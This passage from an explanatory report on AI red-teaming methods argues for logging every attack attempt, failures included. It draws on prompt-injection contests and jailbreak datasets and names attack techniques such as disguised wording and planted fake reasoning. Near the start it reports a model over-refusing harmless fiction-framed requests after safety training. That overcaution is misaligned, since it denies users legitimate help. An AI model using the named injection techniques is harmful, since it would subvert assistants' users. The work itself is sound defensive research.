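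Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary harmless requests instead. Afterwards it refused none of 100 similar requests, but it refused more of XSTest, especially questions with a fictional or role-play framing. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The model may have learned to treat fiction as a sign of an attack, which ordinary requests would do little to correct. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that look-alike requests work better. It does show that a model can refuse none of the ordinary requests in a test and still over-refuse other harmless requests.

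## Logging that keeps the full distribution of attempts

When a red team sets up its logging software, it largely decides what it can later learn from its data. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that the problems they found in published success rates are "often infeasible to correct for post hoc" unless the log is very detailed. The team can't always rerun the attacks either, because the developer may have withdrawn the model or the attackers may no longer be available.

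A usable log has one row for every attempt, including those that nobody sent for judging. Each row needs these fields:

| Field | Mistake that an analyst can catch with it |
|---|---|
| Attempt number within the goal | Reading a best-of-K rate as a one-shot rate |
| Full wording of the goal and the rule for success | Counting harmless requests as harmful ones |
| Attacker code | Treating a few people's results as typical |
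| Target model, version and settings | Crediting an attack for a change in the target |
| How the attacker came to face this target | Overrating techniques that people used on weak targets |
| Full input and reply | Keeping false successes and losing real ones |
| Parent turn | Missing retries behind a clean transcript |
| Judge, its version and its score | Confusing a change of judge with a change in safety |
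| Start and end times | Overlooking outages and bursts of automated attempts |
| Stopping rule and actual reason for stopping | Treating hopeless goals like interrupted ones |
| Status and reason for any exclusion | Counting crashed or unjudged runs as failures, or losing them |

The log needs the full wording of the goal because a category name can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 supposedly harmful requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one of the ten requests in that category to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven to be borderline, and two to be clearly allowed.

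The logged settings should include the system prompt, the randomness of the replies and the maximum reply length. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates fall as the target's replies get longer, possibly because judges make different errors on long replies. A difference in length limits could therefore explain a gap in success rates between two studies.

Logging the time and status of each attempt helps identify attempts affected by technical faults. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the count of successful attacks on the model SecAlign 70B stopped rising for a while although attempts continued. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to temporary problems with access to the model. If those attempts stayed in the denominator of the attack success rate, they made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

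The logging software should create a row when an attempt begins and add the outcome later, because otherwise a crashed run may leave no trace. It also needs outcomes besides success and failure for attempts that the judge couldn't evaluate or that nobody judged, because these aren't failures.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't list what they must record for each attempt.

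### Four large logs and what their failures revealed

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released conversations in which crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's early models. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the submissions to Microsoft's email-assistant contest. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the log of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking chatbots. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections into PICorpus, released in October 2026.

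| Log | Size | Success rate | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 38,961 conversations | About 35%, by the attackers' own ratings | Transcript, rating from 0 to 4, model type and size, attacker code |
| LLMail-Inject | 461,640 submissions | Under 1% | Email, scenario, model, defence, outcome of each stage, team code, time |
| Crucible | 214,271 queries | 1.97% | Input, reply, outcome, time |
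| PICorpus | 444,498 distinct texts | 2.2% of the 196,196 with outcomes | Text, source, type of injection, the source's own labels |

These success rates aren't comparable, partly because a record in Anthropic's log is a whole conversation and a record in the others is usually a single message.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random, without telling them which model they faced. Because the log included failed attempts, they could compare how well four kinds of model, in three sizes, resisted attack. The hardest kind to break drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that another model rated least harmful. Giving a model examples of harmless conversations made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers because it had worked well on a fixed test.

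A count of successes would have measured these differences poorly, because the systems received very different numbers of attacks. Almost half of the attacks (17,739) targeted the version of the largest model that used the example conversations, because the team wanted that data for training. The version that used the 16-draft method received only 1,273.

Ganguli and colleagues also took a random sample of 500 attacks on each of two models and asked three reviewers to rate each attack again. Agreement was low. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when ratings were reduced to success or failure. Reviewing only the attacks that attackers rated as successes would not have shown how often a reviewer sees a success where the attacker saw a failure.

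The published fields of Anthropic's log don't include times or attempt numbers, so nobody can work out how many tries a worker needed. They also leave out the less harmful of the two replies the worker saw at each turn.

LLMail-Inject records how far each attack got and whether a defence caught it. In the first phase, about 180,000 emails reached the assistant undetected. The assistant called its sending tool in response to 7,200 of these, and in 3,000 cases it sent the right message to the right address. The defences caught another 183,000 emails, but the log also records how the assistant responded to those. It sent the right message to the right address in 21,400 cases. For every successful attack, the contest therefore recorded about seven that failed only because a defence detected them.

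Abdelnabi and colleagues used these failures to test detectors. They collected about 29,000 distinct emails that had triggered the sending tool, whether or not a defence had caught them. A language model acting as a detector caught 99.4% of those from the first phase, and two versions of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% and 68%. A detector tested only on the emails that had got past it would have scored close to zero.

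They also counted each team's submissions before its first success, which averaged 89 against the text classifier and 506 against the language-model detector. Like the average times in the MHJ study, these averages leave out attackers who never succeeded. In a scenario where attackers had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that attacked the text classifier beat it, compared with 32% of those that attacked the language-model detector. The true gap between the averages is therefore probably wider. The log includes team codes and times, so anyone can redo the calculation with survival analysis.

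In Crucible's log, 1.97% of queries succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Neither rate could be calculated from a log that kept only the 4,214 successes. The rate per query also depends heavily on one challenge, brig1, which drew 55,201 queries and yielded about 17 successes. Without brig1, the rate would be 2.6%.

Mulla and colleagues report that users solved 69.5% of challenges when they used some automation and 47.6% when they worked only by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, so the advantage may come from making more attempts rather than better ones. The labelling method could also understate automation's advantage, because its first step marked any session with ten or fewer queries as manual, which would include a script that succeeded on its fifth query.

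PICorpus has outcomes for only two contests, but it helps compare what attackers try with what benchmarks contain. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,000 attack texts from LLMail-Inject and 4,663 from benchmarks. They found that 69% of the contest texts had disguised wording or form, compared with 5% of the benchmark texts, and 76% imitated the format of a trusted source, compared with 35%. These are shares of attempts, so they don't show which techniques worked.

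Outcomes also affected which contest texts were available to sample. The 4,000 came from about half of the first-phase submissions in a labelled release, and that half included every submission marked as having triggered the sending tool. Those submissions were therefore overrepresented by a factor of almost two.

### Objections to keeping everything

Storage is seldom a good reason to discard failures. If an attempt is 20 kilobytes of text, all 271,588 attempts in the Arena fit in about 5.4 gigabytes. Screenshots need far more space, but a team can delete those and keep the text. Collecting attempts is much more expensive than storing them. Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, or about $1.50 per attack. Deleting the failures would have discarded roughly $39,000 of that work.

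Privacy is a stronger objection. Red-teamers can use codes instead of names, but the conversations may still contain personal details. Ganguli and colleagues found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract such details. Before releasing the data, they removed every conversation that matched a search for items such as addresses and social security numbers. The model had made up at least some of these details.

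A filter that drops every row containing personal details may distort success rates. An address is more likely to appear in a reply if the model has complied, so the filter could remove more successes than failures. Blanking out the details and keeping the rest of the row would avoid this.

Some of the logged content is dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their data to train a harmful model. A failed attempt is often safer to store than a successful one, because the reply may be a refusal, but the attack itself may work on another system. The 21,400 emails that LLMail-Inject's detectors stopped might well succeed against an assistant with no detector.

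Duplicates take up space and can give one attack too much weight, but repeated attempts are the only direct evidence of how reliably an attack works. The same text sent to two targets is also two different tests. Abdelnabi and colleagues released both the 461,640 raw submissions and a set of 208,095 unique texts. PICorpus keeps only distinct texts, which suits a study of how people write attacks but not of how often attacks succeed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded in each phase of LLMail-Inject, whereas 1.4% of the distinct texts in PICorpus did.

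A log can store each text once and link every attempt to it through a hash, a short code computed from the text. Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to find and remove duplicates, but hashes can instead link duplicates to the stored text.

Paid attackers may also produce attempts of little value. Anthropic's workers on one platform earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some of them repeatedly asked for an insulting term that began with a given letter and referred to a given group, changing only the letter and the group. An analyst can give all attacks from one template the same label and check whether the results change when those attacks are excluded.

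Entries that aren't attacks are harder to deal with, because the obvious ways of removing them can select on the outcome. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) built a training set from HackAPrompt, an earlier prompt-injection contest. They dropped very short inputs, such as "Hello!", and treated all the others as attacks. That filter is reasonable, although it may lose some short attacks. They also dropped the levels above 8, partly because few attacks there had succeeded, and so removed the goals with the most failures.

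LLMail-Inject participants sometimes sent harmless emails to see how a defence would react. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted every email that triggered the email-sending tool as an attack, and had a language model classify the others. It labelled about 12,000 distinct emails as not attacks and about 38,000 as unclear. All of these emails failed, because any that triggered the tool had already been counted as attacks. Deleting the first group would raise the success rate per distinct email by about 6%, and deleting both would raise it by about 31%. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept both groups and published the labels, so analysts can calculate the rate with or without them.

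### Who gets to see the log

A team can keep a record of every attempt without publishing them all. The Arena's organisers, for example, gave the complete data only to the two government institutes. They released the small public set of attacks and the test environment, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request.

This arrangement limits misuse, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the published rates or trying a different denominator. The organisers could publish a table with one row per attempt and no attack text. Each row would give the time, the outcome, and codes for the attacker, target, scenario and technique, which would be enough to recalculate most of the rates.

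Microsoft released all of LLMail-Inject, which was easier to justify because the attackers' goal was harmless in itself and participants had been told in the contest rules that their entries might become public. Microsoft withheld its text classifier but published the classifier's output for every submission, so other researchers can still check the results that depend on the classifier.

Companies often keep logs private for commercial reasons too. Ganguli and colleagues list embarrassing publicity among the drawbacks of release, since people could pick out the worst examples. Lakera, which makes the prompt-injection game Gandalf, has more than 40 million private submissions, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Its public dataset has about 279,000.

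### Keeping one failure in a hundred

A team that can't keep every attempt can keep all the successes, a random 1% of the failures and the total counts. For the Arena, this means 8,648 successes and about 2,629 of the 262,940 other attempts, or 4% of the log. Each sampled failure stands for 100, so the estimated success rate is

8,648 / (8,648 + 2,629 × 100) = 3.2%

which matches the rate in the full log. The number of failures in a 1% sample varies by chance, so this estimate would usually fall between 3.1% and 3.3%. The total count gives the exact rate without any sample. The sample is useful for questions that the counts don't answer, such as how often each technique worked, if nobody labelled techniques during the contest.

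A 1% sample of failures is too small for small groups of attempts. Planting fake reasoning steps succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts, so a 1% sample would contain about 133 of the failures. The 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 3.7% to 5.1%. That interval is wider than the range of success rates across 24 of the Arena's 27 strategies, so the sample would be too small to rank the strategies reliably.

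A better plan is to keep a minimum number of failures for each pair of model and scenario. The Arena had roughly 500 such pairs, and a 1% sample would contain about five failures from each. Keeping up to 50 per pair would take at most about 27,000 records. The weight of each failure is the number of failures in its pair divided by the number kept, so the log must include both numbers. A classifier trained to predict success can use the intercept correction instead of weights if all failures are sampled at the same rate.

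The sample can also reveal successes that nobody noticed. About 2,040 of the Arena's sampled failures would be chats that the attacker never submitted. If someone read them and found ten real successes, the full log would contain about 1,000 unnoticed successes, and the success rate would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%. That estimate is rough, because ten cases in the sample are consistent with anything from about 500 to 1,800 in the full log.

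Survival analysis needs the full sequence of tries at each goal, and sampling individual attempts breaks up that sequence. A team can instead keep a short row for every attempt, with the codes, time and outcome, and store the full text only for successes and sampled failures. At 200 bytes per row, the rows for the whole Arena would take up about 54 megabytes. The software must choose the sampled failures at random, because people who pick "interesting" ones bring back the selection that sampling is meant to avoid.

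### Uneven effort and missing attackers

Even a complete log covers only the people who took part, and a few of them usually make most of the attempts. In Anthropic's data, 15% of the workers, or roughly 50 people, made about 80% of the attacks. One Crucible user made 37,698 of the 214,271 attempts, while the median user made 18. In the Arena, five families of near-identical attacks worked across several scenarios, and four of those families each came from a single person.

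A simple formula shows how much this matters. If w₁ is the first attacker's share of all attempts, w₂ the second's, and so on, the effective number of attackers is

1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

The effective number of attackers in a log is one divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the attempts, so 100 equally active people count as 100. For Anthropic's 324 workers, it is at most about 77. For Crucible's 1,674 users, it is at most 32, because one person made 17.6% of the attempts. If attackers differ in skill, Crucible's average success rate is therefore about as uncertain as an average over 32 or fewer equally active people, however many attempts the log contains.

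Attacker codes let analysts account for differences between attackers. They can calculate error bars by resampling by attacker instead of by attempt, or give each attacker equal weight. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a model with a separate term for each worker's ability, and their main comparisons still held. Dziemian and colleagues found that most of the Arena's models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, with no clear link between that number and the success rate. This gives some reassurance about comparisons between models, though the number of attackers is little evidence of their skill.

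No adjustment can add attacks that nobody tried. For example, Anthropic's models had learned some programming, but none of the crowdworkers' attacks asked them to write malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the public data contained no attacks of this type.

Contest conditions also differ from ordinary use. Arena participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action the agent had to take. In LLMail-Inject, teams learned which stages each email had passed and faced no penalty for failures. Real attackers often have less information and more to lose, but they may also have more time and money.

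Damianakis and Psounis roughly compared the LLMail-Inject sample with 13 publicly disclosed real attacks. Disguised text appeared in 69% of the sample and in one of the disclosed attacks, or two counting known variants. Social engineering appeared in 67% of the sample and in two of the disclosed attacks. Thirteen cases are too few to establish how common these techniques are, and disclosed attacks are also a selected group, since most are attacks that worked and that someone chose to report.
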